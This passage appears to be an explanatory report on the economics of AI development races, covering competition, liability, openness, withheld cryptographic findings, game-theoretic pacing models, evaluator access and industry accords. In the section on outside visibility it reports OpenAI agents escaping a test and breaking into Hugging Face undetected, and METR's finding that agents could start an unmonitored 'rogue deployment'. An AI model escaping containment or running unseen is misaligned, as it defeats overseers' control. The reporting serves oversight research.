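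Competition makes the agencies more careful. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Firms in a patent race overspend on speed for a similar reason. Suppose three agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling safety data halves accidents. If the agencies do some of the safety training themselves, each ends up with about 53% more safety data than would be best for their combined profits.

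The lab has weaker incentives because its safety work helps every agency, but it negotiates a separate fee with each one and captures only part of the benefit. The agencies as a group might be willing to pay for more safety, but separate negotiations don't produce it. More competition can also shrink the agencies' profits so much that they invest less in safety overall.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and his argument doesn't easily extend to them. Customers can reward a lab for preventing harm that they would suffer themselves and could recognise and trace to its model. They will pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files, and they can switch if theirs does.

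Customers have much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. They also can't judge the risks of a model that a lab uses only in-house, where the danger in automated AI research may begin. And a lab can't win customers by preventing a catastrophe that nobody saw coming, or lose them after one that ends the market for everyone.

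The law can make a company pay for some harm to outsiders. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms should release an AI system that might be unsafe. If a single firm earns 40 from a safe release and its customers gain another 60, its interests match society's when it pays 40% of any harm. A lower share makes it release too readily, and a higher one makes it too cautious. But no company could pay even a small share of the harm from a large enough catastrophe.

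When two firms compete, liability alone may not be enough to make them test their systems properly before release. The advantage of being first can lead both to release early, even when they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because a firm gains most from an early start if its rival's system also turns out to be safe. An unsafe rival would have to withdraw anyway.

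But Choi and colleagues find cases in which competition makes firms too slow. If two firms' systems are likely to have the same faults, each firm would rather let the other release first and learn from what happens. This gives firms a selfish reason to be careful, at least with faults that show up in use and a company can fix by withdrawing the product. This incentive offers no protection against a catastrophe during development, before there is any release to learn from.

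## Sharing capability findings and releasing model weights

Labs in Gan's model race because a lab that makes progress gets ahead of the others. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and Gan shows that they would then slow down as much as they would under a common rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he warned that openness could bring competitors so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. Both can be right, because they make different assumptions about what a lab still gains by hurrying after publishing its work.

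### If no lab could get ahead

Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes each finding immediately. All the labs then work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability together. Their speed depends on z, the average share of computing power they put into capability research. If one of three labs raises its share by 3 percentage points, z rises by 1 point, and all three finish earlier by the same amount.

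Each lab's payoff is then

e^(−H(z)) × e^(−rT(z)) × (Π/N + B).

This is the payoff from the race, except that labs no longer compete for the prize. Each of the N labs has a one in N chance of winning, whatever it does.

Sharing everything also removes the hazard externality. When labs work separately, a lab that finishes a month later lowers the total hazard by only V/N, where V is the value of a month. With sharing, a lab must cut its research about N times as much to delay the common finish by a month, but it then gets the full reduction. The z that is best for one lab is therefore best for all of them, and they accept another month of delay whenever V is at least the discount rate r, as they would under a common rule.

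In Gan's calibration, the labs therefore take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

### Delays, private research and free-riding

A short publication delay could undo much of this. At full speed, Gan's labs take 18 months to cover the capability range, and they cover the second half in about the last three. If they published three months late, the findings behind that half would stay private until the race was over. A one-month delay would still keep the findings behind the last quarter private until then. Slowing the race to 69 months helps less than proportionally, because the second half still takes under five months.

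A lab could also publish most of its findings and keep the best ones secret. It would then have an advantage over its rivals, because it could use their work as well as its own secrets. Even if labs published everything, they would be equal only if they had equal computing power, as they do in Gan's model. In practice, the lab with the most chips could use the same findings to build a stronger model sooner, so labs might compete harder for chips.

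Among real labs, free-riding would make capability research even slower than under the common rule. Gan's result fixes only the average research share, so one lab could do all the research while the other two did none. This doesn't matter in the model, where research affects a lab only through danger and timing. But real labs could use the chips they need for research to serve paying customers instead, so each would prefer to leave the research to the others.

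Labs could free-ride on safety research in the same way. Gan holds each lab's safety share at 5%, but the effect of a cut can be calculated from his equations. If every lab reduced its share to 1.25%, safety knowledge would build up three-quarters as fast. The probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 89% if the labs were racing, but only from 5.8% to 7.4% under a common rule, because the labs would slow down further. Free-riding on safety is therefore much more dangerous if openness fails to stop the race.

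Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read published findings without publishing their own. If three American labs shared everything and a foreign lab shared nothing, the foreign lab could still get ahead by working faster, and the American labs would be tempted to stop publishing. Gan notes that sharing only among domestic labs would require a limit on foreign access. Today's pattern is nearly the reverse, since a Chinese developer released the best open-weight model while the leading American labs keep their best models closed.

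### A lead that pays for safety

Bostrom used "openness" in a similar sense, to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. He therefore expected more developers to be near the front, with smaller gaps between them.

Suppose an otherwise finished system needs six more months of safety work. A lab with a one-year lead can do that work and still finish first, but a lab that is level with its rivals would fall behind, perhaps letting a less careful competitor win. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system perform worse. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a lab with a large lead could accept that slowdown.

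A larger group of developers is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each developer has an independent 2% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is about 6% with three developers and 64% with fifty.

How much a lead helps depends on the contest sensitivity. The table uses Gan's formula for two otherwise equal labs and gives a lab's chance of winning before and after it pauses for three months.

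| Contest sensitivity per month | Lab that is six months ahead | Lab that is level with its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 61% → 56% | 50% → 44% |
| 0.73 | 99% → 90% | 50% → 10% |

At Gan's value of 0.075, the leader loses about as much from a pause as a lab with no lead does. Bostrom's argument is much stronger when arriving first nearly decides the contest. He was thinking of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, where the winner might shape everything that followed. His argument is weaker in the commercial market, where followers still find customers.

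Bostrom also saw ways openness could help. Developers get clearer feedback about what a system can do than about whether it is safe, so outsiders may be especially good at catching mistakes about safety. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. If developers expect to share in those benefits whoever wins the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety.

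### Where the two arguments part

Bostrom considers a leader with time to spare. Gan's labs start level, so openness has no lead to take away.

Bostrom's account and Gan's model also differ on who gets the next discovery. In Bostrom's account, developers share what they have learned so far, but one of them can still win by adding a final insight, so a lab that pauses gives its rivals time to find it. In Gan's model, every lab gets the final insight at once, so none can win with it.

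Gan's labs also agree about the danger and all want to survive. If one thought the danger was imaginary, it would keep doing research, and its published findings would push the others forward. The other labs could slow the common pace by doing less research themselves, but once they had stopped completely, they couldn't slow it any further.

Partial openness may be worse than either extreme. If labs publish last year's methods and hide this year's, they stay so close that none has time to spare, yet each still gains by hurrying. Armstrong et al.'s model supports this concern, because races in it become more dangerous when teams are closer in capability. Bostrom's argument is a better guide than Gan's result to labs' current releases, since no lab publishes as quickly and completely as Gan's result requires. Gan's result describes what an agreement to share research would have to achieve.

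### Weights, methods and data

FAI's *Calibrating Openness in AI* distinguishes the benefits of different kinds of release. Open weights spread the technology, basic documentation makes audits possible, and publicly funded releases of the whole system could serve science.

A rival lab gains most from a published training method, because it can use the method in its next model. Someone without a data centre can do little with the method but may be able to rent enough computing power to run a finished model. Publishing methods therefore narrows the gap between frontier labs more than releasing weights does, but releasing weights lets more people use a dangerous capability.

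A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practices among developers and countries, and no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model. It proposes tiers of openness based on an assessment of each model's risks.

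Some supporters of open models want the law to exempt such models altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that a law can't address catastrophic risks if it lets anyone post any model online, whatever the government learns about it. His objection is hard to dispute for models that could cause a catastrophe, but it applies less to the many open models that couldn't.

### Why followers release weights and leaders don't

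A developer that is behind gives up less by releasing its weights, because few customers would pay much for its model anyway. The release can also bring it attention. An engineer at Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, wrote in 2025 that the company had released an earlier version partly to build a reputation. He also welcomed the help of outside developers, who had adapted the model to new hardware within a day.

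Recruitment is another motive for openness. Bostrom observed that talented researchers want to publish because it shows other employers what they can do. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that openness attracts talented people and that keeping a model closed protects a company only temporarily, since others will catch up.

A company can also profit from a free model by selling something that people use with it. Bostrom compares this to a software firm that gives away its program and charges for support. Amazon rents out computing power, so it can earn money when customers run Ergo on its servers, even though the weights are free. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg made a related argument for Meta's open models, writing that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

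Governments may encourage openness for strategic reasons. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan supported open models partly because they could become global standards. A country whose companies lack chips has another reason, because foreign businesses can run an open model on their own hardware.

Leading developers earn most of their money by selling access to models that others can't match, so releasing the weights would create free competition for their main product. A lab's policy can change as it moves ahead, as OpenAI's did. Openness was part of OpenAI's public identity at first, but in a 2016 email that the company later published, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. In 2023, OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" withheld the model's size, training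 methods and data, citing both competition and safety.

Bostrom considered this strategy of starting open and closing later. Early findings would probably have spread anyway, so publishing them does little to make the final race closer. But if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness is a weak commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI.

### Two sets of cryptographic findings

Developers can use safety as an excuse to protect a lead, but some findings are dangerous to publish. In late 2026, Anthropic published one set of findings about cryptography and withheld another.

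On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a leading approach to encryption that could withstand future quantum computers. It had shown the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. They published their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), on the same day as the papers.

The main result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth. But the current US standards keep n at 256 and increase security by adding components. CIRG found that at those sizes the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical.

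Publication therefore gave attackers little they could use and gave defenders time to prepare. CIRG expects others to improve the attack. It recommended using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and standardising more alternatives. Anthropic also reported finding no better attacks on unstructured lattices, which CIRG counted as evidence for their security. The reviewers asked AI labs to report failed attempts like this routinely, including what they tried and how much effort they spent. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) likewise argued that stress-testing strengthens the field.

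The other findings concern encryption that people already use. On 2 December, three US agencies (ONCD, NSA and CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of this encryption, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

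Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said on 5 December that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the findings. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

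Other organisations may take much longer. A June executive order gives US government agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). If the companies published a usable attack now, many systems would still be vulnerable to it.

### When secrecy protects the public

Keeping the details secret also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the US standards agency hasn't named the affected algorithms and that experts who know the details can't discuss them. Others have been trying to infer which algorithms are affected from the ones the NSA told organisations to remove. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, is more sympathetic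 to delay and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

Whether to publish a weakness or keep it secret depends on how long attackers would take to find it themselves. Suppose organisations need 18 months to replace a weak system if they know exactly what is wrong with it, but 24 months if the government only tells them to hurry. Publishing the weakness gives attackers 18 months to exploit it. If attackers would need three years on average to find it themselves, secrecy reduces their expected time to exploit it to 6.5 months. If they would need only five months on average, secrecy gives them 19 months, slightly more than publication would. The two policies are about equal when attackers need six months on average.

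Automated research weakens the case for keeping findings secret for long, because it helps attackers make the same discoveries. Two labs separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that another lab with a similar model could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, but they can't add them to someone else's open-weight model. The best open-weight model was only about three months behind on general benchmarks, although that doesn't show how soon such a model could find these weaknesses.

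Secrecy is most justified when publication would help attackers before defenders could respond. Whoever finds the problem should also tell the people who can fix it, and publish the details once it is fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have told the government, but they haven't given a date for publishing their methods. Withholding the dates of their discoveries could protect their lead as well as the public, since the dates would help rivals judge how capable their unreleased models are.

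Keeping a vulnerability secret can give people time to fix it, but hiding a faster training method usually has no such benefit. Secrecy may still protect the public if the method would help careless developers, or if the lab uses its lead to work on safety, as Bostrom hoped. If the lab uses its lead only to build the next model sooner, secrecy mainly protects its business.

### Total research transparency

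In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a proposal that would make almost all AI research open. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow down and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, companies would otherwise have built it in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that its second principle, after buying time, is total research transparency.

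*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan that would let anyone see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results, and run the same experiments. The weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and the plan would also protect customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

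This is almost the opposite of an open-weight release and much closer to Gan's ideal. It also goes beyond publication, because governments and companies that saw a dangerous line of research could agree to ban it. Plan A is designed so that most progress comes from larger training runs, because better algorithms are hard to contain once people know about them.

Those rules partly answer Bostrom's objection, because developers could pause by agreement without needing a lead. But if the agreement collapsed, they would all have the same methods and could start racing from nearly the same position. The plan would also need strict limits on some experiments. If anyone could use the strongest models as freely as a lab's own researchers do, outsiders might find the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding.

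Cotra supports the idea because of her work at METR on a public report about the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems. METR had to justify each question to the companies by showing how it related to that risk. It couldn't simply ask them to describe their training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering problems that nobody had thought of. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and when the group could talk to other people, those people raised many new considerations.

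With total transparency, outside scientists could look for problems without knowing what they would find. Researchers at competing companies would be especially useful, because they have the expertise to recognise a broken rule and a reason to report it. Cotra adds that transparency would make it much harder for a company to train a model to be secretly loyal to the company, which matters if governments and armies come to depend on AI models.

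Cotra also thinks the proposal is very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, but warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether an AI system deserves trust.

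## Seeing rivals' progress and slowing down together

A lab can disclose its progress without disclosing its methods. If an outside evaluator tests a lab's best internal model and publishes the score, rivals learn how capable the model is but still have to work out the training method themselves. Labs that want to slow down together may therefore need much less than full research transparency.

Premise 6 is that rivals cannot see or trust each other well enough to slow down together. Some heads of AI companies have expressed a similar worry. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). In September Amodei publicly called for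 pacing, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon supported him, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026).

### When two labs would rather pace

In the second paper, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed g, slower than a racing firm. The level they have reached is the safety threshold.

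There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both face a risk of disaster, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. If firms pause, the risk remains until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's advances. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

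Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both advance at speed g forever, they face no danger and their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but a hazard of λ a year could end them. With a discount rate of r, the value of each future, as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, is

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

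Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, it is 0.10, so they prefer to pace when the chance of disaster is at least about 10% a year. For a hazard that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally costly.

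Both firms can prefer pacing and still end up racing, because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth from its own progress but is hurt less by its rival's. If the rival keeps racing, a firm that slows down loses (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year, with nothing to offset it. The losses from slowing down together and alone give three ranges.

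| Effective hazard per year | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | The firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Both may race or both may pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing can last, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The same condition therefore determines whether the firms prefer to pace and whether pacing is possible. Whether they might still get stuck in a race depends on the higher figure.

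In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once the firms are level, they pause together until safety catches up, unless they are too far above the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 0.3, they would pause only if safety needed less than about a year to catch up. Two firms that had already raced for more than a year past the threshold would keep going, so an agreement can come too late to stop them.

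Faster research makes pacing harder in this example. If AI doubled the firms' top speed but did not speed up safety research, the figures of 0.10 and 0.25 would rise to 0.30 and 0.75. If AI doubled the speed of safety research too, they would still rise to 0.20 and 0.50, because firms that paced would give up twice as much growth. This assumes that the hazard stays the same, though faster progress could well raise it.

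People who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which range the labs are in. A 75% probability of catastrophe over 18 months, as in Gan's baseline, is an average hazard of 0.92 a year, far above both cutoffs. A 10% probability over the same period gives 0.07 a year, which is too low for pacing. The values of α and β here are invented, so this doesn't show which range the real labs are in. The model also assumes that both labs know the hazard and agree on it, but if one believed the danger was small, it would have no reason to join the other in slowing down.

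### A model that rivals can't see yet

Labs use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model as a fixed period during which a firm's new capability earns no profit, creates no danger and stays hidden from its rival.

A firm can cheat by racing in secret during the lag while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm is ahead by L(1 − g), where L is the length of the lag, and it keeps that lead. The table shows the longest lag at which neither firm gains by cheating, using the same example with a constant hazard.

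| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 55 months |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

Seeing rivals' progress matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make slowing down worthwhile. When the danger is severe, a firm does better by slowing down even if it could cheat unnoticed for years.

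Firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could make this possible.

### Noticing that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, deals with a more drastic choice, in which a firm that stops developing can never start again. The danger ends once both firms have stopped. When the hazard is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

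Firms manage to stop together when each can immediately see that the other has stopped. When a firm learns of its rival's decision only after a random delay, whichever stops first falls behind in the meantime and is still exposed to the danger from its rival. If the average delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster occurs.

In one numerical example, firms that trust each other can keep to a joint slowdown unless detection takes more than 15 years on average. Such slow detection is enough because the example assumes extreme danger, with a hazard rate of 1 per year.

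Doubt about the rival changes this. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With an average detection delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

- If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race forever.
- Between 9% and 17%, willing firms might all stop at once, or nobody might stop.
- Above 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if it thinks its rival would otherwise race forever. If each firm sees a 50% chance that the other is willing, the probability that two willing firms both race forever is at most 4.4%.

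These percentages are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If it were less dangerous, a firm would have more to lose by stopping alone.

Faster detection can initially make an agreement harder to keep. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The table gives the expected value of four plans, again as multiples of current yearly profit.

| Average delay | Stop on an agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first, without an agreement | Race forever |
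|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When detection takes three years, a firm does best to stop on the agreed date, because waiting for proof would mean years of extra danger. When detection takes one year, waiting adds little enough danger to be tempting. Each firm would rather let the other stop first, so the agreement fails, and stopping first is still worse than racing. When detection takes six months, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever, because a willing rival will notice and follow soon enough. At this level of trust, the advantage is so small that the firms could still easily fail to stop.

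Slower detection would be an odd remedy, since it helps only within a narrow range of trust. It would be better to discourage waiting, for example with a penalty for any lab that is still training after the agreed date.

The results also depend on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms remain exposed to what they have already built, a higher level of danger can prolong the race, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less future profit to protect. A growing danger would then discourage them from continuing, but a high, constant danger would not.

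### When information makes a race worse

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take fewer precautions than teams that know nothing about any team's capabilities.

The effect of seeing a rival's progress depends on how close the teams are. For two bitter enemies whose capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, learning that one leads by 0.1 raises the risk from 75% to 90%, but learning that one leads by 0.4 lowers it to 60%. Learning the size of the lead makes the race safer when the lead is more than 0.25, which happens in a quarter of random pairings. In the other three-quarters, it makes the race more dangerous because the teams find they are close enough for cutting corners to be worthwhile. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also studied how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

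In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other afterwards. A team that learns its rival is close can only use that information to compete harder. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can respond to what they see, so a firm has reason to hold back if its rival will notice and do the same.

A lab that sees the score of a rival's best model learns how close the race is, which could tempt it to cut corners. A report that every lab remains below an agreed limit reveals much less about who is ahead, but still helps the labs trust each other. If the labs have agreed to limit their pace, an evaluator could publish only whether they are all below the limit and give exact scores to a regulator. Without an agreement, publishing precise rankings could do more harm than good.

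### What outsiders can see now

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) notes that federal regulation is very light, so companies decide when to report worrying behaviour by their models. The America First Policy Institute argues that the US government's policies on AI and national security don't cover models that companies haven't disclosed.

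A gap between internal and public models already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to hold back for months another model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, uses this example to argue that systems well ahead of anything the public can use increasingly stay inside the labs.

The broadest outside look at these systems is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, could read the models' written reasoning, and saw non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start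 a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

METR gave each company a private report. According to METR, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it published, but they had no editorial control over the public report. METR also said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That is much better than in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. Companies seem more willing to share evidence about danger than about how fast their research is moving, although two assessments are too few to establish a pattern.

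METR published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. In the earlier example, a nine-week delay would be short enough to sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.11. But a single assessment can't detect a lab that speeds up after the evaluators leave. Evaluators would need to be there all the time to enforce an agreement.

Tests can also give a misleading picture of how companies use their models. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI that labs may run models internally before much safety testing and with some safeguards off. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off in a test from which its agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. A company can't reliably tell others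 what its agents are doing if its own monitoring misses it.

Employees see more than outsiders do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Such accounts can alert a regulator to a problem, but they don't give labs a reliable way to check whether a rival has slowed down.

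### Pausing alone

Labs have nevertheless slowed some of their work without an agreement. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

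OpenAI paused for eleven days in September in response to a specific failure. The pause gave the company time to deal with the problem, but it then resumed at full speed, so the pause was not an agreement to slow down.

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, in an essay that Amodei presented as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six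 Weeks*, he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay may be substantial for Anthropic but have little effect on the industry. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have no obligation to wait. The extra weeks could still be valuable if they prevent theft of the new model or improve alignment.

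A lab may also lose less commercially by delaying than the word "race" suggests. If three labs are otherwise equal and contest sensitivity is 0.075 a month, as in Gan, a lab that delays by six weeks lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%.

More serious restraint puts a lab at a much greater disadvantage. Gan calculates what happens if one of three labs cuts the share of computing power it devotes to capability research, while the other two respond in their own interest. Before the cut, each lab devotes 50% to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The third column below shows the restrained lab's chance of winning, calculated here using Gan's formulas.

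| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab limits itself, risk falls only 27% to 30% as much as it would if the same limit applied to every lab. At the lowest share, the restrained lab almost gives up the prize, and the public still faces a 57% risk.

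The rivals do slow down somewhat, but Gan warns that this depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what each lab receives just for surviving, a small slowdown by one lab can make the others speed up.

In Gan's model, each lab would gain by breaking a joint promise to slow down. Labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't threaten to speed up if another lab cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make that threat, which is why their joint slowdown can last without government involvement. Real labs can also change course, but with more than two of them it would be harder to tell which one had cheated, and punishing it by racing would endanger everyone.

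### An accord without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 shows how much the industry has been willing to agree on. According to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

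The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. But even if every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk is 54% if they race, compared with 4% if they follow a common rule on research.

The auditors could also tell other labs whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, since they will see internal models before the public does. That would shorten the lag that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and it doesn't set a pace for auditors to check.

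Amodei's November essay goes further. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place evaluators inside companies with the same kind of access as employees, and set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Continuous access would address the main weakness of a one-month assessment. But evaluators would also learn a great deal about how each lab works, so a company would have to trust them not to pass it on.

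### Shelter for incumbents

Critics of government intervention worry that it would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz as examples.

The economics of patent races partly supports this objection. Firms that race earn less than firms that decide together how much effort to put in, so companies can have a selfish reason to support a slowdown even when there is no danger. Their customers would then wait longer for better products.

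A limit on capability doesn't have to protect the leader's position, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while its rival catches up. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would also leave smaller developers free to close the gap and compete on price. The rule is more likely to shelter large companies from competition if it requires every developer to get a licence or an expensive audit, because large companies can afford these more easily. Regulators could reduce this risk by basing the threshold on capability and keeping the rules light for models below it.

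### Competition law

An agreement among competitors to develop more slowly could also be illegal. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

US antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Justice Department's guidance is to assess qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks his model supports treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim it proves that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

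That distinction is less clear in practice. A company that delays its next model also delays a better product for its customers, and regular meetings about research speed would give competitors a chance to discuss other things. A law that limits every company's speed would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Without such a law, it would be legally safer for each company to decide separately to slow down, in response to public information, than to negotiate a schedule with the others. Independent evaluators could also help here by letting labs learn about each other's progress without meeting.

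### Foreign rivals

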